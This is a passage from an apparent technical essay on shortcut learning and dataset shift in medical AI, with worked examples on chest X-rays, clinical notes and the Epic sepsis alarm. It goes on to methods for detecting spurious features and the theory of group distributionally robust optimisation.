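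Because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. These patients need the model least, since a treated pneumothorax is usually benign while an untreated one can kill. In an emergency department, where few patients have a drain yet, the AUC of 0.77 for cases without a drain is a better estimate of the model's performance. Moving the model there is a subpopulation shift, in which the share of pneumothorax cases with a drain falls from 80% to almost zero.

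The size of the gap is uncertain. If all three AUCs had used the same images without pneumothorax, the overall figure would be 0.91 (0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77) rather than 0.87. The gap also has more than one possible cause. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected better results on cases with drains because these cases were more numerous, because their labels were more reliable, and because drains are conspicuous. Only the last reason involves a spurious feature.

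The general problem is called hidden stratification. A label covers distinct, unmarked subsets of cases, and a model can do badly on one of them unnoticed. This can occur without any spurious feature. A model for hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and detected 98.1% of fractures, but only 90.0% of subtle ones and 91.1% of cervical ones, a less common type. In a collection of limb X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, the AUC was 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Only 60% of the degenerative cases were originally labelled abnormal, so the model had learned from many mislabelled examples.

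Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such subsets:

- An expert can list the important subsets in advance and label them in the test set. This worked for the hip fractures, but it misses any subset that the expert didn't think of.
- A reviewer can search the model's errors for a pattern, which is how the drains came to light. Rare subsets are easy to overlook.
- An algorithm can cluster the test images by the network's internal features and compare error rates between clusters. For pneumothorax, 84% of cases in the low-error cluster had a drain, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster. On the limb X-rays, the same method hardly separated the subsets at all.

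Group DRO requires a group label for each training case, but the NIH data had no column for drains. More generally, *Beyond Metadata* (2026) argues that group-robust methods typically assume developers can identify the relevant groups, while clinically important failures don't always follow the recorded attributes.

### Race, sex and age in chest X-rays

Demographic attributes can predict a label for several reasons. A disease may be more common in one group, patients from that group may reach the hospital later in their illness, or doctors may diagnose the same illness less often in some groups. A network that can infer the attribute from the image can base its prediction partly on the label's prevalence in that group, just as the pneumonia models used prevalence at the hospital.

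*Reading Race* (2021) showed that standard models can be trained to predict patients' self-reported race with high accuracy from several types of medical image, in both private and public datasets. The models succeeded even when the researchers cropped the images, corrupted them or added noise. Clinical experts cannot identify race from the same images, so a radiologist checking a model's output could not tell whether the model was treating Black patients differently.

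Later in 2021, in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues instead examined the errors classifiers made on three large chest X-ray collections and a fourth that combined several sources. Underdiagnosis here means labelling an ill patient as healthy, which can delay treatment. The classifiers consistently underdiagnosed under-served groups more than others, including female patients, Black patients and patients of low socioeconomic status.

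Such gaps persist in newer models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* evaluated a model trained on images and text. On the MIMIC images, its underdiagnosis rates differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Groups with more underdiagnosis tended to have less overdiagnosis, in which the model labels a healthy patient as ill.

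A model that used group prevalence would produce this inverse pattern. Suppose that every X-ray looks clear, doubtful or abnormal. Among ill patients the shares are 10%, 30% and 60%, and among healthy patients they are 60%, 30% and 10%. A doubtful image is equally likely in either case, so it leaves the patient's risk at the prevalence of the group. If the model recognises two groups with different prevalences and flags every risk above 50%, it flags doubtful images in only one of them:

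| | Prevalence 60% | Prevalence 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients whom the model misses | 10% | 40% |
| Healthy patients whom it flags | 40% | 10% |

A model that did not use the group would have the same two error rates in both columns. But unequal error rates do not prove that a model uses the group. Ill patients in one group may have milder disease, and healthy patients in it may have clearer lungs, as one might expect of younger people. A model that uses only the appearance of the lungs will then also miss more of the ill patients in that group and flag fewer of the healthy ones.

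Being able to recover race from a model's features doesn't prove that the model uses race to predict disease. The last layer of a disease model usually computes a score $s = w\cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the list of features the network extracts from the image, $w$ holds their weights and $b$ is a constant. Let $\delta$ be the average difference in $h$ between two groups of patients. If $\delta$ is large relative to the variation within each group, a second classifier trained on $h$ can tell the groups apart. But the average difference in the disease score is $w\cdot\delta$, which can still be zero.

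For example, a network might have one feature that measures how opaque the lungs are and another that measures body shape. If the disease score gives body shape a weight of zero, the network encodes sex without using it. A nonzero $w\cdot\delta$ does not prove that the network uses sex either, because one group may have more disease and therefore more opaque lungs.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found information about age, race and sex in the features of models trained only to detect disease. On this reasoning, the finding shows that the models encode this information, not that they use it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, state that it remains unclear how to establish use. One method they explore is resampling the test set, which can give the groups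 the same mix of ages and diseases before comparison. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, apply the same distinction to large pretrained networks.

### Language models reading clinical notes

Whether a model uses demographic information is easier to test with text, because a researcher can change a patient's stated sex without changing the medical evidence. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, did this with discharge summaries from the i2b2 2008 Obesity Challenge, which experts had annotated for the presence of 16 diseases. The researchers asked LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct, a small language model from Meta, whether each patient had a given disease, once with the patient described as male and once as female. They used between 243 and 598 summaries for each disease.

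Changing the stated sex changed the answer in 25.1% of cases overall, from 9.7% for gout to 53.5% for hypertension. Since the evidence in the summary was the same both times, at least one of the two answers must have been wrong when they differed. Studies of encoding cannot show this effect on the output.

It is less clear that the model had learned to associate sex with disease. Gout is much more common in men, yet it had the lowest rate of changed answers. According to the paper's methods section, the sex changed only in the prompt, although the abstract describes swapping a word in the notes. A prompt could therefore describe a woman while the note below it referred to "him", and this contradiction may have changed some answers. It would also help to know how often a neutral change of wording alters the answer.

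Sakib and colleagues' remedy needs neither retraining nor knowledge of the spurious feature. A language model processes its input in successive layers, and a technique called the logit lens converts the state at any layer into scores for possible answers. At each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculate the margin

$$m_\ell = z_\ell(\text{Yes}) - z_\ell(\text{No}),$$

where $z_\ell$ is the score. They compare the margin at an early layer, near the point where the model first commits to an answer, with the margin at the last layer. If both favour the same answer and the preference has grown by more than a set threshold, the method pushes the output towards that answer. If the preference has not grown enough and the early layer favoured "Yes", it pushes towards "No". In all other cases it leaves the output alone.

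This fixed 17.7% of the model's errors and spoiled 1.3% of its correct answers. Its effect on dependence on the stated sex was modest and uneven:

| Disease | Answers that changed with sex, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| Diabetes | 35.1% | 21.5% |
| Venous insufficiency | 30.2% | 33.8% |
| All 16 diseases | 25.1% | 21.5% |

The researchers also tested a spurious feature that comes from the notes themselves. The task was to decide whether a patient used drugs, based on SHAC, a set of annotated social histories. Sakib and others had already found that language models infer drug use from mentions of alcohol or smoking. Deleting those mentions changed 31.7% of the answers before the correction and 16.8% after it.

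All the models in these experiments had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the rates may not hold for the far larger models now in use. But size alone may not solve the problem. Sakib and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation in which changing only a patient's gender or race affected GPT-4's ability to rank the correct diagnosis first in 37% of cases.

### The timing of laboratory tests

The test results and times in structured health records partly reflect medical judgement. A doctor who is worried about a patient orders more tests and doesn't wait until morning. The patient's poor condition causes both the order and the later death, so the order predicts death without contributing to it.

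Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how well such traces predict survival. They used the records of all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in one year. For each of 272 laboratory tests, they compared two predictors of whether a patient would be alive three years later: the test's result and when doctors had ordered it.

The presence of a test in the record, whatever its result, was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests, after adjustment for age, sex and race. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. The other 22, which included cholesterol tests and others typical of routine check-ups, were associated with better survival. The timing or the result improved the prediction for 174 tests, and timing was more useful than the result for 118 of them.

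White blood cell counts show why. An abnormal count can mean infection or leukaemia, among other things. These were the survival rates for patients tested at two different hours:

| Time and result of the count | Alive after three years |
|---|---|
| 4 am, normal | 85.4% |
| 4 pm, abnormally low | 93.0% |
| 4 pm, abnormally high | 91.4% |

Patients with a normal result in the middle of the night did worse than patients with an abnormal one in the afternoon, because doctors generally see only sick patients at 4 am. Whether the patient was in hospital or at a clinic explained only part of the effect. Agniel and colleagues add that some laboratory values vary naturally over the day, so not all the information in the timing comes from hospital routine.

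The amount of data in a patient's record also indicates how sick the patient is. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared surgical patients using the five- or six-class scale that anaesthetists use to grade general health. Patients in class 4 had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as the healthiest patients, in class 1. A researcher who keeps only patients with plenty of data will therefore select sicker patients.

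Researchers can also mistake the effects of care routines for biology. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a daily rhythm in the blood glucose of critically ill patients at first looked like an effect of the body clock. Later work traced it at least partly to more frequent sampling of sicker patients.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. The University of Michigan Hospital had to switch off its sepsis alarm in April 2020. That alarm was the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a logistic regression that scores inpatients for sepsis risk every 15 or 20 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

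In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, of which 7% involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

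Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company objected that the researchers had chosen a low cut-off, suitable for a team that wants to flag many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do first. A higher cut-off would reduce false alarms, but it would miss even more cases and leave the AUC at 0.63. Epic also pointed to 183 patients with sepsis (one for every 38 stays flagged) whom the alarm would probably have caught and clinicians might have missed.

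The study shows that the model transferred badly, but not that spurious features were the reason. Karandeep Singh, one of its researchers, gives another explanation in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. The hospital, the label and the timing of the predictions had therefore all changed.

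The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a comparison of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. This may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients, which would be dataset shift without any spurious feature.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, came closer to isolating a spurious feature. They kept the hospital, the model and the definition of sepsis fixed across 77,582 stays at Michigan, and changed only which scores counted. For comparison, they built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. The AUCs were as follows:

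| Scores that counted | Epic model | Model without orders |
|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | – |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Before an order for a blood culture | 0.53 | – |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, at least one of them came before the patient met the criteria. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, who led the study, says she suspects that the model's inputs encode "clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis". If they do, the alarm comes too late to be of much use, because a doctor already suspects sepsis.

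The drop from 0.87 to 0.62 is poor evidence for this, because once sepsis has set in, a patient's vital signs reveal it too. The drop from 0.62 to 0.47 is better evidence, but the score of the model without orders also fell, by 0.09 compared with 0.15 for the Epic model. More than half of the decline might therefore have happened without any reliance on orders. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 when they met the criteria, so less data is available earlier in a stay.

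Kamran and colleagues used the highest score in each stay before the cut-off time, which may also have lowered the AUCs. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, while the median stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours and so offered many more chances of a high score. This difference could help explain how a model does worse than guessing.

Epic released a second version in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as an ensemble of decision trees that each hospital trains on its own data. It still takes medications and procedures as inputs. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems:

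| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians showed suspicion | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that cut-off | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The first version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 in the same health systems. The new version performed almost as well when Wong and colleagues excluded scores recorded after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, so it cannot have got most of its performance from those orders. The label still depended on clinicians' judgement, since a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. The study also excluded 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because they arose in the first hour, before a blood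 count was available.

All four health systems had tuned the second version to their own patients, so these results do not show how well it would transfer to a new hospital without adjustment. Even with this tuning, a cut-off of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of cases as a cut-off of 37 at Emory. A hospital that used another's cut-off could get far too many alerts or far too few.

An alarm with a modest AUC can still be useful. MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, reports that when staff could see the Epic warnings, emergency patients received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients given usual care. However, Kamran and colleagues cite an evaluation that found no improvement in time to antibiotics.

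### When a care-process variable is legitimate

Deleting every trace of medical care from the data would be a mistake. Agniel and colleagues argue that a blood count ordered at 4 am reflects the doctor's experience and impression of the patient, much of which appears nowhere else in the record. They suggest that insurers could use such variables to predict costs or life expectancy. An insurer gains from knowing that a doctor was worried, but a sepsis alarm based on the same variables would alert doctors to a concern they already have.

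The variable must also have the same relationship to the outcome where the model is used. In a hypothetical hospital, doctors order blood cultures only when they suspect sepsis, so 60% of patients with sepsis have an order and 5% of the others do. An order therefore multiplies the odds of sepsis by 12. If 5% of all patients have sepsis, those with an order have a 39% risk. A second hospital has the same prevalence but takes cultures from everyone with a fever, which covers 70% of patients with sepsis and 35% of the rest. There, an order only doubles the odds, and patients with one have a 9.5% risk. A model from the first hospital would overestimate their risk fourfold, even though the disease and the patients were the same.

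This is concept shift, and it can also happen within one hospital when a new protocol changes what doctors order. The model can also cause the shift. Wong and colleagues warn that alerts may affect how often and how early clinicians order cultures and antibiotics.

Leaving out a column may not remove the information it carries. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model whose developers filled in every missing laboratory value with an estimate, but the model still had partial access to information about which tests doctors had ordered. A hospital that keeps such variables can fit the model to its own routines, as the second Epic version does, but must refit it when those routines change.

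## Detecting that a model relies on a spurious feature

Showing that a model relies on a spurious feature requires evidence both that the feature predicts the label in the training data and that the model's predictions depend on the feature. Most tests provide only one of these, and external validation, the most common test, provides neither.

### What a drop at another hospital proves

Yesil (2026), in *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care*, summarises a study from the *Journal of Future Artificial Intelligence and Technologies* that tested a model for sorting pregnant women by risk. The model uses age, blood pressure, heart rate, blood glucose and temperature. Its developers trained it on Asian benchmark data, and the researchers tested it on 382 records from three hospitals in south-western Nigeria:

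| | Internal test | Nigerian hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.964 | 0.865 |
| Sensitivity at 80% specificity | 95.7% | 74.5% |
| Expected calibration error (average gap between predicted and observed risk) | 0.045 | 0.234 |

The model did worse, but several causes would fit these figures. A different share of high-risk women could explain the calibration error, but not the lower AUC. The training data also mattered. In Nigeria, models trained on one public collection had an AUC of 0.920, while those trained on another had an AUC of 0.816.

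Among the third of women with the highest blood glucose, the AUC was only 0.581, and the model flagged two thirds of those who were not at high risk. The model may have relied too heavily on glucose, but a sound model's AUC would also fall in this group, because the women in it differ less in glucose. The confidence interval for the AUC is also wide (0.430 to 0.732).

A model for predicting perinatal death performed poorly in Ghana. *Predicting complications in hypertensive disorders of pregnancy* (2025) lists differences in patients, treatment and data collection as possible reasons, along with poor modelling and missing predictors, but does not conclude which one was responsible.

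A model can perform well on data from another hospital and still rely on a spurious feature. For example, a pneumothorax model that relies on detecting chest drains would perform well at any hospital that also X-rays patients after inserting the drains.

### Splitting a drop into parts

With labelled cases from both hospitals, one can estimate how much of a drop comes from changed inputs and how much from a changed relationship between inputs and outcome. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, do this by comparing the model's errors on similar patients. Let $R_P(x)$ be the average loss on patients with inputs $x$ at the training hospital $P$, and $R_Q(x)$ the same at the new hospital $Q$. They define a shared distribution $S$, which gives most weight to patients who are common at both, and split the rise in loss into three parts:

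$$\underbrace{E_S[R_P]-E_P[R_P]}_{\text{inputs}}+\underbrace{E_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{relationship}}+\underbrace{E_Q[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{inputs}}$$

The first part is large if the new hospital has more of the patients whom the model already found difficult, and the last if it has difficult patients who were rare in training. For a simple example, suppose that patients differ only in age:

| | Under 65 | 65 and over | All patients |
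|---|---|---|---|
| Share at training hospital | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Share at new hospital | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Share in shared distribution | 64% | 36% | 100% |
| Error rate at training hospital | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| Error rate at new hospital | 10% | 30% | 22% |

In the shared age mix, each age group's share is proportional to $pq/(p+q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are its shares at the two hospitals. With this mix, the overall error rate would be 10.4% at the training hospital and 17.2% at the new one. Of the 14-point rise, the older population therefore accounts for 7.2 points (2.4 + 4.8), and worse predictions for patients of the same age account for 6.8.

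Real records have too many inputs for such a table. Cai and colleagues instead train a classifier to tell the two sources apart, and give more weight to cases that could have come from either. In one experiment, a model that predicted employment from census data was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where they had trained it, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The three parts of this drop were 0.78, 6.29 and 1.35 percentage points, so most of it came from a changed relationship between the inputs and employment. The researchers had caused that change by withholding from the model people's level of education, which differs between the states. When they added education to the inputs, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. A change in an unrecorded variable can therefore look like a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome.

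*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) divides the drop more finely. Its method needs a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, and treats each variable's distribution given its causes as something that may have changed. It estimates the model's performance under every combination of changes, then credits each change with its Shapley value, which is its average effect over all the orders in which the changes could happen. In the example above, changing only the ages would raise the error rate from 8% to 14%, and so would changing only the error rates within each age group. Making both changes would raise it to 22%. Each change adds 6 percentage points if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so each is credited with 7.

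The researchers tried this method on a model that predicts death in intensive care, trained on hospitals in the American Midwest and tested in the South. They had removed some older patients from the training data to create a known shift. The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this to age. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data reduced the gap by 36.6%.

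However, the answer depends on the graph. The same data can arise when a change in disease alters the measurements or when a change in the measurements alters the outcome, and the method would attribute the drop differently in each case. The data alone are generally not enough to identify the right graph.

Both methods also need some patients at each hospital to resemble patients at the other. This is a serious problem for X-rays, because networks can identify the hospital from nearly every image. Neither method identifies which features are spurious. Both attribute the drop in performance to a changed relationship between inputs and disease if a familiar scanner mark no longer goes with disease at the new hospital, or to changed inputs if the new hospital's marks are unfamiliar. To find the feature, researchers have to experiment on the model or its training data.

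### Hiding the relevant part of the image

A model that still detects lung disease when the lungs are hidden must be using something else. To test for this, researchers outline the clinically relevant region in each image, then measure the model's AUC with that region hidden or with everything else hidden. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) applied this test to 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest. They hid either the lungs alone, following their exact outline, or a rectangle around them, which also hides the lungs' shape and the heart.

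A network trained and tested on chest X-rays with the rectangle containing the lungs removed had an AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia. A logistic regression on birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached only 0.60, so the rest of the image must have contained useful information beyond these three variables. But because the network was trained without the lungs, its result doesn't show that a model trained on whole images would use the same information.

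Better evidence comes from a network trained on full images. For all five conditions studied, it did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. For atelectasis, effusion (fluid around the lungs) and pneumonia, its AUC on the lungs alone was close to 0.5 or lower. The unfamiliar black background may have caused part of that fall. Some real signs of disease also lie at or beyond the edge of the lungs, so the researchers asked a radiology resident to read masked images. With the lungs hidden, the resident found only 2 of 35 cases of disease, and one of those was an enlarged heart that was still visible.

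The same test on photographs of the retina at first seemed to clear the model. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, by comparing the size of the cup at its centre with the size of the whole disc. These were the AUCs for networks trained and tested on the same type of image:

| Visible part of the image | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full image | 0.68 |
| Disc only, exact outline | 0.78 |
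| Disc only, rectangle | 0.64 |
| Everything but the disc, exact outline | 0.58 |
| Everything but the disc, rectangle | 0.44 |

The networks seemed to rely on the optic disc, as they should. But the outline of a mask reveals the disc's size, which by itself is not a sign of glaucoma, and even a rectangular mask that hides the disc's shape does this. When Sourget and colleagues enlarged the masks in only one class of images, the AUC of the network given only the disc rose from 0.78 to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement they tried. Some of the network's original performance may therefore have come from disc size.

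Heat maps would not have revealed this problem. The researchers made them with SHAP, which covers patches of an image and measures how the prediction changes. SHAP correctly highlighted the optic disc, but it could not show whether the network used the disc's size or the cup inside it. On chest X-rays, it highlighted pacemakers as evidence of an enlarged heart, a shortcut a doctor would recognise. In images without lungs, it highlighted areas near the edges for no apparent reason. The researchers add that SHAP may miss scanner noise altogether.

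### Testing the training data for shortcuts

Contrast and sharpness affect the whole image, so masking cannot remove them. Zhang, Griner and colleagues identified both as possible shortcuts in Covid-19 data and built a detector for each. They split 46,894 normal chest X-rays at random into two halves and altered the contrast or sharpness of one half. A network that learned to tell the halves apart could only have learned the alteration, because none of the images showed disease.

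The researchers then ran two checks on each detector, using Covid-19 images from Henry Ford Health, an American health system that had collected positive and negative cases at the same hospitals over the same months. The first check was that the detector's score should not separate infected from uninfected patients on the original images. The AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56, and they would have been further from 0.5 if Covid-19 itself changed the score. For the second check, the researchers altered the contrast or sharpness of one class, and the detectors then separated the classes perfectly.

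The researchers then applied the detectors to COVIDx, a public collection from the developers of COVID-Net, and to three collections curated by medical professionals. On COVIDx, the sharpness detector separated infected from uninfected patients with an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detector with an AUC of 0.81. On the other three collections, the detectors' AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. A disease model trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 internally and 0.57 to 0.61 on those three collections, while one trained on the Henry Ford images had an AUC of 0.78 internally and 0.75 to 0.79 externally. COVIDx therefore contains a shortcut, and the external results suggest that the disease model used it or another shortcut in the same data.

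Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, look for shortcuts without naming one in advance. They shuffle the pixels of every image, the time points of every heart tracing or the words and letters of every note, then train a new model on the result. As in Dack and Dai's shuffling experiment, only the overall distribution of values survives. The researchers treat whatever the new model learns as shortcut and subtract it from the original model's internal AUC to estimate its AUC at another hospital:

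$$\text{AUC}_{\text{estimated}} = \text{AUC}_{\text{internal}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{shuffled}} + 0.5$$

They compared the estimate with results on outside data (small discrepancies come from rounding):

| Training data | Internal | Shuffled | Estimated | External |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC X-rays, tested on CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MIMIC and NIH X-rays, tested on CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
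| CheXpert X-rays, tested on MIMIC | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Covid-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans for interstitial lung disease | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Electrocardiograms | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Discharge summaries, for readmission | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Across all the datasets, the internal AUC was on average 0.20 too high and the estimate 0.04 too low. The estimate's errors in opposite directions partly cancel in that average, but its typical error was only about 0.05. Adding NIH images to the MIMIC ones raised the shuffled AUC and lowered the external one, as one would expect if the network had learned to recognise the hospitals.

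The method is valid only if shuffling removes all useful information, which may not hold for the electrocardiograms. One of the two diagnoses was hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle that often produces larger voltages. Shuffling the time points changes the order of the voltages but not their size, so the formula probably subtracted a real sign of disease. The method would also miss a shortcut that doesn't alter the distribution of values.

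The shuffled model is also separate from the model under test. Its AUC measures how much a network could learn from the leftover features, and the formula assumes that the original network gained exactly that much from them. For CheXpert, the uncorrected internal AUC of 0.79 was closer than the formula's estimate to the true external AUC of 0.77.

### Changing how strongly a model encodes an attribute

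Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, test whether a model uses an attribute such as age as a shortcut for predicting disease. The attribute must be recorded for every case. They train networks with one output for disease and another for age, both based on the same internal features. They vary how the age output affects those features during training, so that some networks encode age more strongly than others. If the gap in error rates between younger and older patients is larger in networks that encode age more strongly, the networks are probably using age as a shortcut.

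The researchers trained 125 networks for each task. To measure encoding, they froze each network's features and trained a new output to predict the patient's age from them. The table gives the rank correlation between strength of encoding and unevenness of errors, with the signs set so that a positive number means that the two rise together:

| Disease and attribute | Training data | Correlation |
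|---|---|---|
| Effusion, age | Original | 0.22 |
| Effusion, age | Patients with effusion made 11 years older on average | 0.67 |
| Effusion, age | Ages balanced | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Enlarged heart, race | Original | 0.47 |
| Acne, age | Original | 0.18 (not significant) |

The correlation was strongest with the deliberately biased data and absent with the balanced data, which is good evidence that the test works. The results also confirm that a network can encode age without relying on it heavily. Among networks whose features predicted age to within about nine years, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data and 47% after training on biased data.

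Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was present for effusion in the original data (correlation 0.22, p = 0.016) but was not the cause of uneven errors for acne (correlation 0.18, p = 0.075). The two correlations are too similar to support such different conclusions. Only the first is significant at the usual threshold, and training more networks would make even a weak correlation significant.

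Shortcuts are harder to identify when they involve an attribute that affects the risk of disease, such as age. A model can use age legitimately, so Brown and colleagues count its effect as a shortcut only if it changes fairness without considerably improving performance. For effusion, networks that encoded age less were slightly fairer but also less accurate overall. Training them to encode age less may have removed useful information along with the shortcut.

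Running many tests together does not necessarily show whether a model relies on a spurious feature. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 detection methods that work on a network's internal features. On artificial data with no shortcut, three of the methods reported one every time. On chest X-rays from Stanford, six to eight methods flagged sex, but excluding those three reduced the count to three to five. Requiring at least seven of 12 methods to agree eliminated false alarms on the artificial data. However, many of these methods detect only that a network encodes an attribute, not that it uses the attribute to make predictions.

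### Turning a detected feature into a group label

A test can find only a feature that someone has recorded, outlined, simulated or, as with chest drains, separated by clustering. Group DRO also needs the feature's value for every training case. Hospital records often list the scanner used and the patient's age and sex. For drains, developers could label a sample of the training images by hand and train a classifier to label the rest, though its mistakes would put some patients in the wrong group. Developers would have to divide a continuous feature, such as contrast, into bands. If a masking test shows only that a model uses something outside the lungs, it does not provide a group label.

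The next step is to combine the feature with the diagnosis. For drains, this gives four groups, and a model that simply equates a drain with a pneumothorax is right in two of them:

| | Drain visible | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | Right | Wrong |
| No pneumothorax | Wrong | Right |

Grouping patients by drain alone would mix those for whom the shortcut works with those for whom it fails, and the average could hide the failures. The four groups formed by drain and diagnosis separate them, provided that each group contains some training cases. Each additional feature with two values doubles the number of groups, so adding sex and scanner type makes 16, some of which may contain only a handful of patients.

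## Group DRO: the objective, the algorithm and the need for regularisation

Once every training case has a group label, developers can train a model to do better on the group where it does worst. Group DRO, a special case of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), is one way to do this. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) traces DRO back to work by Scarf in 1958.

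### Minimising the worst expected loss

ERM minimises the average loss under one distribution, that of the training data. DRO starts from an uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$, a collection of distributions that the model might meet in use, and minimises the expected loss under the worst of them:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; E_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(y, f_\theta(x))\big]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, and "sup" means the highest expected loss within the set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call the set an ambiguity set and require its members to be consistent with what the developer knows about the data. One can picture the formula as a game in which an adversary picks the worst distribution in the set and the learner picks the model that copes best.

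The method's behaviour depends on the choice of set. A common choice is a divergence ball, which contains every distribution within a fixed distance of the training data. In effect, the adversary can give more weight to any training case as long as the weights do not stray too far from equal. It will therefore favour the cases with the highest losses, whatever the reason for them.

Some losses are high only because of chance. Suppose that 5% of a set of identical patients die, and that the adversary may count any case up to five times, while reducing the weight of others to compensate. It will count each death five times, so deaths make up 25% of the weighted data. The robust model then predicts a 25% risk for patients whose risk is 5%. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) argues that such methods can be too pessimistic because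 they protect subpopulations whose high observed losses may be random noise. It proposes restricting the adversary to subpopulations defined by the inputs, so that the adversary cannot select patients by their outcomes.

A divergence ball can also fail to protect a group. Suppose one model is wrong about 8% of patients, who make up an entire group, and another is wrong about 9% of the patients in every group. If the adversary can again count each case up to five times, the worst-case error rates are 40% and 45%, so the first model ranks higher, even though it is wrong about everyone in one group. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that, for a large class of divergence balls, ranking classifiers by worst-case error gives the same order as ranking them by ordinary error, as long as the worst-case error is below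 100%. With common training losses and a fully flexible model, the method also yields the classifier that is best for the training distribution.

Hu and colleagues therefore let the adversary change only the proportions of user-defined groups. They tested this method with linear classifiers in 12 experiments on public datasets, and measured the error rate under the worst allowed change in proportions. This worst-case error rate was lower than ERM's in 11 of the 12 experiments for the group-based method, but in only two for the divergence-ball method. However, the group-based method's ordinary error rate was higher than ERM's in 11 experiments.

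### Why the worst mixture is a single group

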